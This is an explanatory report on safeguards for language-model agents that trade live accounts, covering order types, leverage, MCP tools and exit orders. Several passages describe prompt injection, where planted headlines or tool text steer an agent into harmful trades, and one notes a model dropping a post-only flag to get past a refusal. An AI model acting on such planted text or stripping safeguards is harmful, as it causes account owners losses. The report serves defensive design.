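# Safeguards for language-model agents that place live trading orders

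## How orders reach a market and where a language model comes in

A language-model trading agent is a program that gives a large language model market data, account records and often news, then turns the model's output into orders to buy or sell. Some of these programs only suggest trades to a person. Others hold the credentials of a funded account and send orders to an exchange or broker on their own. A completed trade is usually final because someone else now owns the other side of it, and exchanges cancel trades only in the narrow cases defined by their error rules. Safeguards therefore have to act before the order trades or limit what the order can do. Designers can use special order types, identifiers on orders, code that checks each order, limits at the broker, and rehearsal without real money. Most of these safeguards are older than language models, and all of them act somewhere on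 an order's path to the market.

### The order book

An exchange keeps an order book for each instrument, which lists resting buy orders (bids) and sell orders (asks) sorted by price. The highest bid and the lowest ask make up the quote, and the difference between them is the spread. If a bitcoin contract is quoted at $60,000 bid and $60,010 ask, the spread is $10, or about 0.017% of the price.

A limit order specifies the worst price its sender will accept. Suppose the lowest ask for bitcoin (BTC) is 60,010. A limit order to buy 0.05 BTC at 60,000 joins the queue of bids and waits, perhaps forever, while one at 60,010 or higher trades at once. A market order has no price limit and trades against whatever orders are in the book. If sellers offer only 0.03 BTC at 60,010 and the next ask is 60,020, a market order for 0.05 BTC buys 0.03 at the first price and 0.02 at the second, paying an average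 of 60,014 per BTC. In a thin book, the same order could pay much more.

Every trade has a maker, whose order was resting in the book, and a taker, whose order traded against it immediately. Most exchanges charge the taker the higher fee. The taker also pays the spread. Someone who buys 0.05 BTC at $60,010 and immediately sells it at $60,000 loses $0.50 before fees. This loss is small, but it adds up for a program that trades all day.

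Sending an order and getting a trade are separate events. The exchange may reject the order, leave it open, fill part of it or fill all of it, and it reports each outcome as it happens. A second after sending a buy order for 0.05 BTC, a program may have bought 0.05, 0.03 or nothing. To find out, it has to query the exchange or listen for the reports.

### Leverage, perpetual futures and liquidation

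The notional of a position is its quantity times its price. Leverage is the notional divided by the account's equity, which is the cash in the account plus or minus the running profit or loss. A trader who buys bitcoin itself with cash cannot go above a leverage of 1, but a trader in derivatives can.

A perpetual future is a derivative that follows the price of an asset, such as bitcoin, and has no expiry date. The holder never receives the asset, but posts collateral, called margin, and gains or loses the price change on the full value of the position, called the notional. Since no expiry date pulls the contract back to the asset's price, exchanges use funding payments to do so. At fixed intervals, the holders of long positions (the buyers) pay the holders of short positions when the contract trades above the asset's price, and the shorts pay the longs when it trades below. At a funding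 rate of 0.01%, a long position of 0.10 BTC at $60,000 pays $0.60. These contracts developed on crypto exchanges, and ordinary brokers now offer them too. Robinhood, a large US retail broker, offers a version that trades around the clock and settles every 15 minutes, as its chief executive Vlad Tenev told investors on 27 October 2026, according to 金融界's Chinese account of the call, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

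An exchange liquidates a position, closing it by force, when the account's equity no longer covers a required minimum called the maintenance margin. Suppose an account with cash C buys a quantity q at price P₀, and the exchange sets the maintenance margin at a fraction m of the position's notional value. At a later price P, the equity is C + q(P − P₀), and the exchange liquidates once this falls to mqP. Setting the equity equal to the maintenance margin gives the liquidation price (qP₀ − C) / (q(1 − m)). The table applies this formula to an account of $10,000 that buys at 60,010, using an illustrative maintenance margin of 1% and leaving out fees and funding.

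| Quantity bought | Notional | Leverage | Liquidation price | Fall needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 BTC | $6,001 | 0.6 | none | – |
| 0.50 BTC | $30,005 | 3.0 | about 40,414 | 32.7% |
| 5.00 BTC | $300,050 | 30.0 | about 58,596 | 2.4% |

A $10,000 account holding 0.10 BTC survives even if bitcoin goes to zero, but if it holds 5 BTC, an ordinary day's price movement can trigger liquidation and cost about $7,070. Misplacing the decimal point by two places turns an order for 0.05 BTC into one for 5 BTC, and an exchange that permits leverage of 30 will accept it.

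### Keys, tools and the agent loop

A program sends orders through an exchange's application programming interface (API), a set of requests that the exchange's computers accept. An order request lists the instrument, side (buy or sell), quantity, order type, price, and sometimes a few flags. To show that it is entitled to trade, the program usually uses an API key, which consists of an identifier and a secret. The program signs each request with the secret, and the exchange checks the signature. Anyone who holds the secret can do whatever the key permits. The exchange cannot tell from a signed request whether a person, a fixed rule or a language model chose the trade, so a valid signature is not evidence that the order makes sense.

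The language model enters before the request exists. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies, describe a loop of perception, memory, reasoning and execution, with market outcomes fed back into the next round. One turn of a simple version goes as follows:

1. The program fetches the quote, the account's position and perhaps some headlines, and places them in the model's context (the text that the model works from).
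2. The model writes out some reasoning and then a tool call, which names a function such as "place order" and fills in its arguments: buy, 0.05 BTC, limit, 60,000.
3. The program runs that function, which signs the request and sends it.
4. The exchange's answer goes back into the context as text, and the model either makes another call or stops.

The model produces only text and has no direct connection to the exchange. Its only information about the account is text that the program supplied. A conventional trading program copies a quantity exactly from one variable to another, whereas a model writes the quantity afresh each time and can write a different one. The account's position may also have changed since the program fetched it for the model's context.

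Developers used to write the functions for each broker by hand. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that spares them this work. An MCP server is a program that gives a model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes, and carries out the model's calls to them. Any application that supports the protocol can use any such server. Interactive Brokers customers, for instance, paste one web address into the AI application of their choice, according to the company's *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that an agent on Robinhood's server can read the account's value, buying power, positions and order history, and can buy and sell. However, *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) points out that MCP puts each tool's description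 and each returned value directly into the model's context, so an outsider who can alter either of them has a way to influence the next order.

### Advising, proposing and sending

How much a faulty output can cost depends on what happens between steps 2 and 3. A model that only advises has no order tool. It reads and comments, and a person who wants to act on a comment enters the trade by hand. The Australian arm of the broker IG took this approach with a read-only MCP server, according to Finance Magnates' *ThinkMarkets Launches MCP Server*.

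A model that proposes trades writes out each one completely in a structured format, and a person or a rule-based program decides whether to send it. This protects the account only to the extent that the person or program actually examines the proposal.

When a model sends orders itself, its tool call becomes an order with no further decision. A single product can let a model either propose orders or send them. According to Robinhood (2026), its in-app agents ask the customer to approve each trade by default, but the customer can turn this off at any time.

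Most research prototypes do not send orders to a market. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a second paper by Wang and Saxena (2026), covers 15 academic designs. Seven have released code, and none of the seven releases includes code for executing orders. In the survey by Xia and colleagues, 80 of the 185 studies describe and test systems that produce tradable actions, but the tests include backtests on past prices and simulations as well as live trading. Many systems released by brokers and independent developers, however, can place orders. Wang and Saxena scored 26 such systems for their options study, of which 22 can place orders and 17 can execute them with no mandatory human step. They included every broker interface they found but picked some of the open-source projects for variety of design, so 17 in 26 does not estimate the share of agents in use that trade unattended. The sample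 does show that unattended trading is a common design and that brokers support it.

### How many agents trade live accounts

Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own agents in May 2026, at first for shares only and through a separate account. Robinhood said more than 150,000 customers had opened such an account by 29 September. That was about one in 190 of its 28.7 million funded customers at the end of the month (Robinhood, 2026). On the October earnings call, Tenev said agentic accounts held over $250 million, as 金融界 reported. That is about $1,700 per account based on the September count, or less if the number of accounts had grown since then. The total was less than 0.1% of the assets on the platform.

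Robinhood also stated that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) described this as agents "transacting" that often, but a tool use may only be a price check. Thirty million uses across 150,000 accounts is 200 per account per day, and an agent that wakes every 15 minutes and makes two calls each time already reaches 192 without placing an order. The figure is good evidence that many agents run around the clock, but it is very weak evidence of how much they trade.

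In September, Robinhood also announced a version of the agent inside its own app, where a customer picks a model and types instructions in plain English, without setting up a connection. Roberts reported that week that all customers had access, but the company posted that it was "coming soon" to eligible US customers. On the October call, Tenev described in-app trading as available but at an early stage.

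StockBrokers.com, a comparison site, reviewed 14 brokers in September 2026 and found that seven run their own server for AI agents, a count that Wang and Saxena cite. Its guide, *Best Brokers for AI Trading Agents in 2026*, included only connections that the broker provides, that reach a funded live account, and that customers can use without a waiting list. This ruled out Charles Schwab and E*TRADE, where outside developers had built the only MCP servers, using the brokers' official APIs. The count therefore omits some brokers whose customers can still connect an agent. Sikder (2026) reported in *Webull Lets US Retail Traders Place Trades via Natural Language* that Webull opened its server to US clients in June, and Roberts lists eToro, Public and Coinbase among the firms that accept customers' agents.

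Ten brokers that sell contracts for difference (bets on a price change, common outside the United States) brought agents to live accounts within half a year, and nine of them rely on Anthropic's Claude models, according to Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*. The same article noted that no regulator had yet written rules specifically for AI agents in retail accounts. Spotware, whose cTrader software serves many such brokers, released servers that let outside AI tools place trades. Finance Magnates' *Spotware Opens cTrader to AI Agents* repeats the company's claim of more than 11 million traders, but that figure describes the software's reach, not the number of people who have connected an agent.

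Counts of open-source projects are even weaker evidence. Of the 215 public options-trading agents that Wang and Saxena found on GitHub, 198 dated from 2026, but 129 had appeared in the two weeks around one hackathon, and 161 had no stars from other users.

If an agent loses money, the customer bears the loss. The Decoder reported that Robinhood holds its customers responsible for every trade, including those an agent makes without asking. Robinhood's risk disclosures warn that agentic trading can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time."

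### An example account

To test the safeguards, this report uses an imaginary account that holds $10,000 and trades a bitcoin perpetual future quoted at 60,000 bid and 60,010 ask. An agent runs its loop every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, and its usual purchase is 0.05 BTC. The owner allows no order above $4,000 and no position above 0.10 BTC.

A normal purchase at the ask has a notional of $3,000.50, which is under the order limit. The largest order permitted at that price is about 0.066 BTC. Two normal purchases reach the position limit, with a notional of $6,001 and a leverage of 0.6. A 1% fall in bitcoin's price then costs the account about $60. A long position within these limits cannot end in liquidation, but nothing enforces them yet. Unless a program checks orders against the limits, an order for 5 BTC goes to the exchange like any other.

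The perpetual is a simple example because its orders have few fields to get wrong. Options leave more room for error. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price. In an example from Wang and Saxena, a trader sells a put at $100 and buys another at $95 as protection, for a net receipt of $1 a share. The trader can lose at most $400 on this pair. If the agent leaves out the protective purchase, the trader could lose up to $9,900, even though the order is still based on the same view of the share.

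In the example account an order can go wrong in five ways:

- **A poor decision:** the agent buys 0.05 BTC exactly as it intended, bitcoin falls 5%, and the account loses $150.
- **A wrong field:** the agent means to buy 0.05 BTC and writes 0.5, which makes an order of $30,005.
- **An order sent twice:** the exchange's reply gets lost, the agent tries again, and the account holds 0.10 BTC instead of 0.05.
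- **A false belief about the account:** the agent sells 0.05 BTC to close a position that has already closed, and so opens a short position.
- **An order induced by someone else's text:** a planted headline in the news feed leads the agent to sell everything it holds.

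## Post-only orders: what they prevent and what they let through

A post-only order is a limit order that may rest in the order book but may not trade on arrival. If a buy order arrives priced at or above the lowest ask, or a sell order at or below the highest bid, the exchange cancels it or moves it to a price at which it can rest. Any other post-only order joins the queue like a normal limit order, and the exchange does not check its price again.

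Traders mostly use post-only orders to make sure they pay the maker's fee. These orders have a second benefit when an agent places them, because the exchange will refuse some that the model priced wrongly. It will not refuse orders that are wrong in other ways, and an order resting in the book carries risks that an immediate trade does not.

### Names and variants

Most crypto exchanges cancel a post-only order that would trade immediately, but they use different names for this order. Binance's spot market has a separate order type called LIMIT_MAKER. A reply in the developer-forum thread *Is there a way to tag a limit order* gives another Binance name, GTX, which goes in the field for how long an order stays valid. Kraken's *Add Order* uses the flag "post", which works only with limit orders. Hyperliquid's *Order types* uses ALO, for "add liquidity only". Hyperliquid rejects an ALO order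 that would cross the spread, according to the outside developer Polynode.

Coinbase rejects an entire post-only order if any part of it would trade immediately, according to *Create a new order*. Suppose the only BTC offered below 60,020 is 0.03 BTC at 60,010. Coinbase would then reject a post-only order to buy 0.05 BTC at 60,010, including the 0.02 BTC that could have rested in the book.

Other venues can reprice a post-only order that would trade immediately, instead of cancelling it. Pacifica's *Order Types* says the exchange cancels an ALO order that would trade, but moves a "top-of-book" order to the best price at which it can rest. Nasdaq lets the customer choose between cancelling and repricing through a connection setting. If the lowest offer for a share is $10.15, the exchange either cancels a post-only order to buy at $10.15 or displays it at $10.14, as Nasdaq's *Post-Only Order*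 (2026) explains.

Nasdaq also makes an exception that weakens the protection against wrong prices. It executes a post-only order if the gain from the better price outweighs the cost of trading as a taker. In Nasdaq's example, the taker fee and the lost maker rebate total $0.006 a share. An order to buy at $10.16 would gain $0.01 a share by trading at $10.15, so Nasdaq executes it. Under the same rule, if an agent means to bid $10.14 but enters $11.14, the post-only flag does not stop the order from executing immediately. The agent pays $10.15 rather than $11.14 because the order trades only at the best price.

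### Comparison with other instructions

An immediate-or-cancel order trades as much as it can on arrival, and the exchange cancels the rest instead of leaving it in the book as it would with a plain limit order. A fill-or-kill order trades in full on arrival or not at all. The table applies all four instructions to the book above, with 0.03 BTC on offer at 60,010. It assumes that the exchange cancels post-only orders that would trade on arrival, instead of repricing them.

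| Instruction | Buy 0.05 BTC at 60,010 | Buy 0.05 BTC at 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain limit | 0.03 trades, 0.02 rests | 0.05 rests |
| Immediate-or-cancel | 0.03 trades, nothing rests | no trade, nothing rests |
| Fill-or-kill | no trade, nothing rests | no trade, nothing rests |
| Post-only | no trade, nothing rests | 0.05 rests |

Post-only contradicts immediate-or-cancel and fill-or-kill, and Coinbase treats a request that combines them as invalid.

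Unlike a post-only instruction, a price collar rejects an order whose price is too far from the current market, whether or not the order would trade. A collar of 5% around 60,005, the midpoint of the example quote, accepts prices from about 57,005 to 63,005. A plain buy order at 62,000 passes this collar and trades at once, while a post-only order at that price does not trade. A buy order at 6,000, with a digit missing, fails the collar but can rest in the book as a post-only order. Exchanges therefore run the two checks separately. Coinbase's *Close Position* lists one refusal code for post-only prices and others for prices outside a band or too far from the market.

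### A wrong price and a wrong quantity

Suppose the example agent means to bid 60,000 for 0.05 BTC but writes 66,000. If the order is post-only, an exchange that cancels post-only orders that would trade immediately will cancel it, because 66,000 is above the lowest ask of 60,010. A plain limit order would trade at once, buying at 60,010 and then at higher asks, up to 66,000, until it had bought 0.05 BTC.

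The cost of that mistake depends on the book. If sellers offer 0.05 BTC at 60,010, the agent pays $0.50 more in total than it intended, plus the taker fee. If they offer only 0.01 BTC there and the next ask is 65,900, the purchase costs $3,236.10, which is $235.60 more than buying all 0.05 BTC at 60,010. The flag therefore matters most in thin markets, while in busy ones it mainly saves fees.

A post-only instruction also catches some orders on the wrong side. Suppose the model writes "sell" instead of "buy" at a price of 60,000. The exchange refuses the order only if the highest bid is 60,000 or above, because the order would then trade against that bid.

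A post-only order can have a sensible price but the wrong quantity. Suppose an agent places a post-only order to buy 0.5 BTC at $59,990. The exchange accepts it because the price is below the lowest ask, but the order is worth $29,995, more than seven times what the owner allows. If it fills, a 1% fall in price costs the owner about $300, instead of $30 at the intended size.

The post-only check tests only the price. Coinbase notes that post-only limit orders have no maximum size. On a spot market, the account's $10,000 balance would still stop this order, because Coinbase sets aside the full price of a limit purchase plus the fee. An exchange for perpetual futures requires only margin. Post-only also lets through an order sent twice, a sale of a position that has already closed, and a trade induced by a planted headline, as long as each is priced to rest on the order book.

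An exchange can refuse a post-only order even when the model made no mistake, because the price may move before the order arrives. In an example from Bybit's *Order Types Overview*, a trader sends an order to buy at 9,000 when the lowest ask is 9,001, but the ask has fallen to 8,995 by the time the order arrives. With a plain limit order, the trader would start buying at 8,995, a better price than they asked for, and pay the taker fee. A post-only order would buy nothing. Such refusals will happen more often the longer a model takes to write its order.

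### Unfilled orders and adverse selection

A resting order may never fill. If bitcoin rises from 60,005 to 61,000 without anyone selling at 60,000, an agent that bid 60,000 gains nothing from correctly predicting the rise. Buying 0.05 BTC at the ask would have gained $49.50. The agent can raise its bid, but changing the price puts the order at the back of the queue, according to Kraken's *Order lifecycle*.

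A resting order is most likely to fill when the price is about to move against it, an effect called adverse selection. The agent gets its 0.05 BTC when bitcoin falls and sellers come down to its bid, but sellers are less likely to accept 60,000 when the price is rising.

An invented case shows how this can cancel the benefit of a better price. Suppose the midpoint, now 60,005, is equally likely to rise or fall by $60 in the next few minutes. Someone who buys at the ask of 60,010 loses $5 per BTC on average, which is half the spread. A bid at 60,000 makes $65 per BTC if it fills and the price rises, and loses $55 if it fills and the price falls. If it filled equally often in both cases, it would gain $5 on average. But suppose it always fills when the price falls and only half the time when it rises. The average result per BTC bought is then

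(−55 + ½ × 65) / 1½ = −15.

The maker bought $10 cheaper but still did $10 worse than the taker. That $10 shortfall is about 0.017% of the price, so the resting order comes out ahead only if the maker fee is lower than the taker fee by more than 0.017 percentage points. This comparison also leaves out the price rises that the maker missed.

The size of the effect in a real market depends on the instrument and on how quickly the maker can react. Kraken has responded to the effect by adding a 20-millisecond delay to incoming orders that would trade immediately. According to its *Maker Protection*, the delay has applied on selected derivatives markets since 24 September 2026 and is meant to give makers time to react to new information. Post-only orders and cancellations are exempt. The rule is good evidence that resting orders can go stale within milliseconds, but it does not measure how much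 their owners lose as a result.

### Orders that outlast the reasoning behind them

The example agent runs every 15 minutes, an interval 45,000 times as long as Kraken's delay. Suppose it bids for 0.05 BTC at $60,000 per bitcoin at noon, and at 12:04 bad news sends the price down to $59,400. The order fills, and when the agent next runs at 12:15, the position is down $30. The model might have decided against the position if it had processed the news first, but the agent was not running. A program that watched the market continuously could have cancelled the order.

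An expiry time limits this exposure. By default, an order on Coinbase stays open until it fills or its owner cancels it, but the sender can set it to expire after a minute, an hour or a day. Kraken accepts expiry times from five seconds to a month on its spot market. The example agent could set each order to expire after 14 minutes, so that none is still open at the next turn, or after one minute if it trades on news. Orders that expire sooner are less likely to fill. Some exchanges also offer timers that cancel all of an account's resting orders if the program stops sending messages.

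Kraken's spot market also accepts a deadline, set 2 to 60 seconds ahead, and rejects a new order that has not reached the matching engine by then. This protects against delays in transit, but not against the half-minute a model may have taken to respond to an old quote before the program sent the order.

### Loops after a refusal

When an exchange refuses an order, a conventional program follows a fixed rule, whereas a language model chooses what to do each time. On Binance the refusal message is "Order would immediately match and take.", as a reply in *Order would trigger immediately error* shows. If the model resends the same order, the exchange will keep refusing it until the market moves. Retrying once a second makes 900 attempts in 15 minutes. Binance has error codes for too many new orders within an interval and for a ban on the sender's IP address after excessive requests. During such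 a ban, a program also cannot cancel its resting orders from that address.

It is more expensive if the model responds to the refusal by resubmitting the order without the post-only flag, because the exchange then executes the order priced at 66,000. Code should therefore set the flag where the model cannot change it, and should also handle refusals. For example, it could move the order once to the current highest bid, then wait for the model's next turn.

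Repricing can also be automatic. Hyperliquid offers a "chase" order, which keeps moving a post-only order along with the best bid or ask until it fills or the trader ends it. This feature runs in a browser tab, so the developer of an agent that trades through the API would have to write an equivalent. The code needs a worst acceptable price, or it will keep raising a buy order for as long as the market rises.

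### Why urgent exits need another kind of order

A post-only sell order has to be priced above the highest bid, so it fills only if a buyer comes up to its price. In a falling market, buyers are lowering their bids, and the order may go unfilled. Suppose the example account offers its 0.10 BTC at $60,010, but a minute later the highest bid is $59,700. The agent cancels the order and offers at $59,710, but by then the highest bid is $59,400. The exchange has accepted both orders, but neither has filled, and each $300 fall costs the account another $30.

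The Toronto Stock Exchange's *Order Types* describes post-only as meant for "orders without immediacy", and other exchanges' rules make the same distinction. According to Kraken's *Other order options* (2025), customers cannot combine post-only with a stop-loss limit order, which the exchange activates once the price has fallen to a set level. Binance allows a pair of orders in which one cancels the other. Its *Cancel open orders (TRADE)* states that the take-profit order may be a LIMIT_MAKER, but the order that limits a loss must be a stop order.

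Some markets, including Kraken's derivatives markets, allow triggered orders to be post-only. On these markets, code that adds the post-only flag to every order could turn a stop-loss into a resting order that nobody fills. The rule "always post-only" should apply only to orders that open or enlarge a position.

Exchanges sometimes restrict new orders to post-only. According to notices from Kraken (2022), its spot markets were in this mode for about 12 minutes during maintenance on 1 September 2022. Traders could only place post-only limit orders or cancel existing orders. Hyperliquid has a similar period during network upgrades, when market orders do not fill. No order lets an agent exit its position quickly during such a period, so only the position's size limits the loss.

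### Orders that leave nothing in the book

Some designers instead avoid resting orders entirely. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, describes a prediction-market agent that sends fill-or-kill orders. This suits a slow model well because, once the exchange has responded, the agent has either the whole quantity or none of it, and no order remains that could fill while the model is idle. The program does not have to track partial fills or cancel anything.

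In exchange for this simplicity, the agent pays the spread and the taker fee on every trade. If the example agent alternated between buying and selling 0.05 BTC on its 96 daily turns, it would complete 48 round trips at $0.50 each and pay $24 a day in spread, or 0.24% of the account, before fees. The cost would be very small for an agent that trades twice a week.

Fill-or-kill orders also lack the protection against wrong prices that post-only orders provide. An order to buy 0.05 BTC at a mistaken limit of 66,000 fills as long as sellers offer that quantity at or below the limit. The design therefore needs a price collar, or code that calculates the limit price from a fresh quote. For instance, a limit of 60,030 would ensure that 0.05 BTC costs at most $1 more than it would at the ask. A wrong quantity still fills whenever the book is deep enough.

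### Predictable orders in thin contracts

Other traders can also see a resting order. In a busy bitcoin perpetual, a bid for 0.05 BTC is hard to pick out among the others. But with options, each combination of strike price and expiry date has its own book, and an agent's order may be the only one visible there.

Wang and Saxena describe an attack that exploits this. A trader watches an agent's displayed orders and the public record of trades, and works out which conditions make it buy. The trader then plants text that triggers a purchase, sells to the agent, and collects the spread plus whatever the agent overpays. Each trade is small and looks normal, so the trader can repeat the attack.

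The argument is plausible, but Wang and Saxena derived it from how options markets work and did not test it on a running agent. It also applies only when an agent with fixed rules accounts for most of the trading in a contract, which limits it to very thin markets. Fill-or-kill orders would hide the agent's bids but not its trades, and the attacker could still post the ask that the agent is about to take. Varying the time and size of orders makes the pattern harder to read. Hyperliquid's tool for splitting up large orders can randomly vary the size of each part by up to 20%.

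### Choosing between them

A post-only order is the better choice for opening a position when the agent can accept missing the trade, the instrument trades actively enough to hide the order, and the fee saving outweighs the likely loss from adverse selection. The order needs an expiry shorter than the agent's loop and a separate limit on size. It also works for taking a profit at a price above the market.

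A fill-or-kill order with a tight price limit is better than a post-only order when the reason for the trade will be out of date within minutes, or when the program cannot reliably keep track of open orders. If a partial fill would still be useful, an immediate-or-cancel order serves the same purpose and fails less often. An order to cut a loss should be able to trade on arrival and accept a partial fill, because a fill-or-kill sale leaves the whole position open if there are too few buyers.

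## Reduce-only orders and protective exits

An order that closes a long position is an ordinary sell order. If the position is smaller than the program has recorded, the excess opens a short position, and if the position has already closed, the entire order does. A reduce-only order carries a flag that prevents this. The exchange fills the order only if it is on the opposite side from the position, and only up to the position's size.

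A reduce-only order can move a position towards zero but not past it, whatever quantity the model outputs. Let q be the position, positive for a long and negative for a short. A reduce-only order to sell a quantity s can fill for at most min(s, q) if q is positive, and for nothing otherwise. A reduce-only order to buy s can fill for at most min(s, −q) if q is negative.

### When a stop and the model both sell

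Suppose the example account is long 0.05 BTC, bought at 60,010, with a stop-loss that sells 0.05 BTC once the price falls to 58,800. At noon the program reads the account and passes the position to the model. Ten seconds later the price hits 58,800 and the stop-loss sells the position. Ten seconds after that the model, whose context still shows a long position, also sells 0.05 BTC.

Without the reduce-only flag, the account ends short 0.05 BTC, with no stop protecting the new position. If bitcoin is back at 60,010 by the next turn, the short has lost about $60, on top of the $60 lost on the original position. With the flag, the exchange rejects the model's order and the account ends flat.

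The stop also needs the reduce-only flag, because the model may sell the position before the stop triggers. Deribit, a crypto derivatives exchange, describes a trader who bought at $3,900 and set a reduce-only target at $4,000 and a reduce-only stop at $3,800. If the target fills and the price then drops to $3,750, the stop triggers but sells nothing. But if the trader has bought again in the meantime, the leftover stop closes the new position at a price chosen for the old one, so a program should cancel leftover stops.

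The reduce-only flag only prevents an exit order from exceeding the size of the position. If an agent holding 0.10 BTC means to sell half but sends the order twice, it ends up with no position instead of 0.05 BTC. A planted headline can still make the agent sell everything.

### Trimming, refusing and cancelling

Exchanges differ in how they handle a reduce-only order that is too large. Deribit trims it to the size of the position, and WhiteBIT's *What is the Reduce-only order parameter?* describes the same adjustment. According to Kraken's *Send order*, the company's futures exchange refuses an order that would not reduce the position at all, and its reply to an accepted order includes the quantity it removed. A program should read that number. If the model tries to sell 0.08 BTC and Kraken removes 0.03, the model was using the wrong position size.

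The differences matter more for orders already in the book. Suppose the account is long 0.10 BTC, with a reduce-only order to sell 0.10 at 61,000, and the agent then sells 0.02 at the market. Deribit cuts the resting order to 0.08. Under Paradex's *Order Instructions*, the exchange cancels any resting reduce-only order larger than the remaining position, so the remaining 0.08 BTC has no exit order. Neither exchange enlarges a resting reduce-only order if the agent buys more.

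Deribit also caps the total size of all resting reduce-only orders at the size of the position. Suppose an account is long 0.10 BTC and has two reduce-only sell orders for 0.05 BTC each, at 60,500 and 61,000. If it adds a third for 0.08 BTC at 60,200, the new order would fill first, so Deribit keeps it whole, cuts the order at 60,500 to 0.02 BTC and cancels the one at 61,000.

On Paradex, placing a plain limit order can cause an exit order to be canceled. In one of Paradex's examples, a trader is long 100 ETH (ether) and has two reduce-only orders to sell 50 each, at $4,500 and $4,600. If the trader then places a plain limit order to sell 1 ETH at $4,400, Paradex cancels the order at $4,600. A model could therefore remove the exit for half a position by placing one small order.

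A post on Binance's developer forum, *Why do you get 'reduceOnly rejection' errors*, gives three reasons the exchange rejects a reduce-only order: there is no position, other open orders would close it first, or the account is close to liquidation. In the last case, the exchange may refuse the exit when the owner needs it most. dYdX accepts the reduce-only flag only on immediate-or-cancel orders, so a reduce-only order there cannot rest in the order book.

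### Hedge mode

By default, a futures account has one net position in each contract. In hedge mode, it can hold a long and a short position at the same time, and each order specifies which one it applies to. On Binance, a "sell" order with position side "long" closes a long position, while a "sell" order with position side "short" opens a short one, as *Enable Hedge Mode on Futures API* explains.

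Binance's *Change Multi-Assets Mode (TRADE)* states that a program cannot send the reduce-only flag in hedge mode. The position side field gives the same protection, since Binance refuses a "sell long" order when there is no long position to close. But a model can get this field wrong. If it writes "short" instead of "long", the sale opens a short position and leaves the long one untouched. A developer in the forum thread made the reverse mistake, sending "buy" with "short" to open a short position, and Binance refused the order because that combination closes one. Code should fill in this field instead of the model, and it should check the account's mode before it trades.

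### Spot accounts

According to Bybit's *Place Order*, the reduce-only flag works for perpetuals, futures and options, but not on the spot market. A spot account that cannot borrow can sell only the coins it holds, so the model's second sale in the example above would fail. But if the owner also keeps 1 BTC of savings in the account, the sale goes through and takes 0.05 BTC from the savings.

Bybit reserves the coins for a spot stop-loss or take-profit order before the order triggers. This prevents a double sale, but the program has to cancel the stop before it can sell those coins another way, which leaves them without a stop until the sale goes through. Bybit's spot conditional orders reserve nothing until they trigger, so a conditional order and a separate sale can both go through if the account holds enough coins.

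A share account that can borrow can also end up short if the same position is sold twice. Interactive Brokers' *OCA Types* describes "one-cancels-all" groups, in which filling one order cancels or reduces the others. With the "block" setting, the broker routes only one order from the group at a time, so two cannot fill together. This prevents a double sale by the stop and target orders if both are in the group, but not one caused by a separate sell order from the model.

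### Two strategies sharing one position

The exchange applies the reduce-only rule to the account's net position. Suppose strategy A is long 0.05 BTC and strategy B is short 0.03 BTC in the same contract, so the account is long 0.02 BTC. If A sends a reduce-only order to sell 0.05 BTC, only 0.02 BTC can fill. If B tries to close its short with a reduce-only buy order, the exchange rejects it because the account is long.

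A user of the trading-bot service Gainium reported this problem in *Bot error on bybit inverse perpetuals*. The user was already trading the contract by hand and through another bot. A new bot could open its short position, but Bybit refused the purchases meant to close it because they were on the same side as the account's position.

Here the flag blocks correct exits. A plain order from A to sell 0.05 would leave the account short 0.03, which is B's position. When both strategies are long, the flag can allow a wrong exit. If A sends its exit twice, the second order closes B's position, and the exchange accepts it because it reduces the account's net position. Hedge mode can separate a long strategy from a short one but not two long ones. A subaccount for each strategy solves both problems.

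### When a smaller position carries more risk

A smaller position is not always safer when it is part of a combination, so the assumption behind reduce-only orders can fail. One example is the option spread from Wang and Saxena, which consists of a sold $100 put and a bought $95 put. The table shows the result per contract at expiry if the trader keeps both puts and if the trader sells the $95 put beforehand. The figures include the $100 net receipt but exclude the proceeds from that sale.

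| Share price at expiry | Both puts | Only the sold put |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | +$100 | +$100 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $80 | −$400 | −$1,900 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

Below $95, the bought put gains a dollar for every further dollar the sold put loses, so the total loss stops at $400. An order to sell the bought put opposes an existing position and does not exceed its size, so it meets both conditions for reduce-only. Yet it raises the worst possible loss from $400 to $9,900.

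A model could plausibly send this order. The bought put costs money and usually expires worthless, so text calling it a drag on returns can sound like sensible advice. Wang and Saxena build their main attack on this argument. They apply it to a trade the agent is about to open, but it works just as well on a position the agent already holds.

To close the spread safely, a program can buy back the sold put first or close both puts in a single order. A program that trades options should therefore compare the worst loss of the whole position before and after a closing order, and refuse the order if it would raise that loss. Wang and Saxena found that only 4 of the 22 systems able to place orders compute and enforce a maximum loss before entry.

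The same problem arises without options. If an account holds 0.05 BTC on the spot market and is short 0.05 BTC in the perpetual, the two positions nearly cancel out. A reduce-only purchase that closes the short leaves the owner exposed to price changes on the full 0.05 BTC.

### Brackets

A bracket attaches a stop-loss and a profit target to a position when it opens. If the example agent buys at 60,010, a bracket with a 2% stop and a 4% target puts the stop at 58,809.80 and the target at 62,410.40. On 0.05 BTC, the agent loses about $60 at the stop or gains about $120 at the target, before fees. If every position ended at one of these prices, the agent would break even by reaching the target one time in three.

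A stop closes a position after a set price move, so the size of the loss still depends on the quantity held. If a misplaced decimal point leaves the example account holding 5 BTC, the stop triggers before the exchange liquidates the position, but the account still loses about $6,000, or 60% of its value.

The stop may also sell at a worse price than its trigger, or not at all. In an example from Hyperliquid's *Take profit and stop loss orders (TP/SL)*, a stop has both its trigger and limit price at $10, and the market falls straight from $11 to $9. The order will probably rest at $10 without filling. With a limit of $8, it would probably fill between $9 and $8. Hyperliquid's market stops allow 10% slippage, so a position with a stop 2% below its entry price could lose nearly 12% in a collapse, if the exchange measures slippage from the trigger price.

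### Evidence from a fleet of agents

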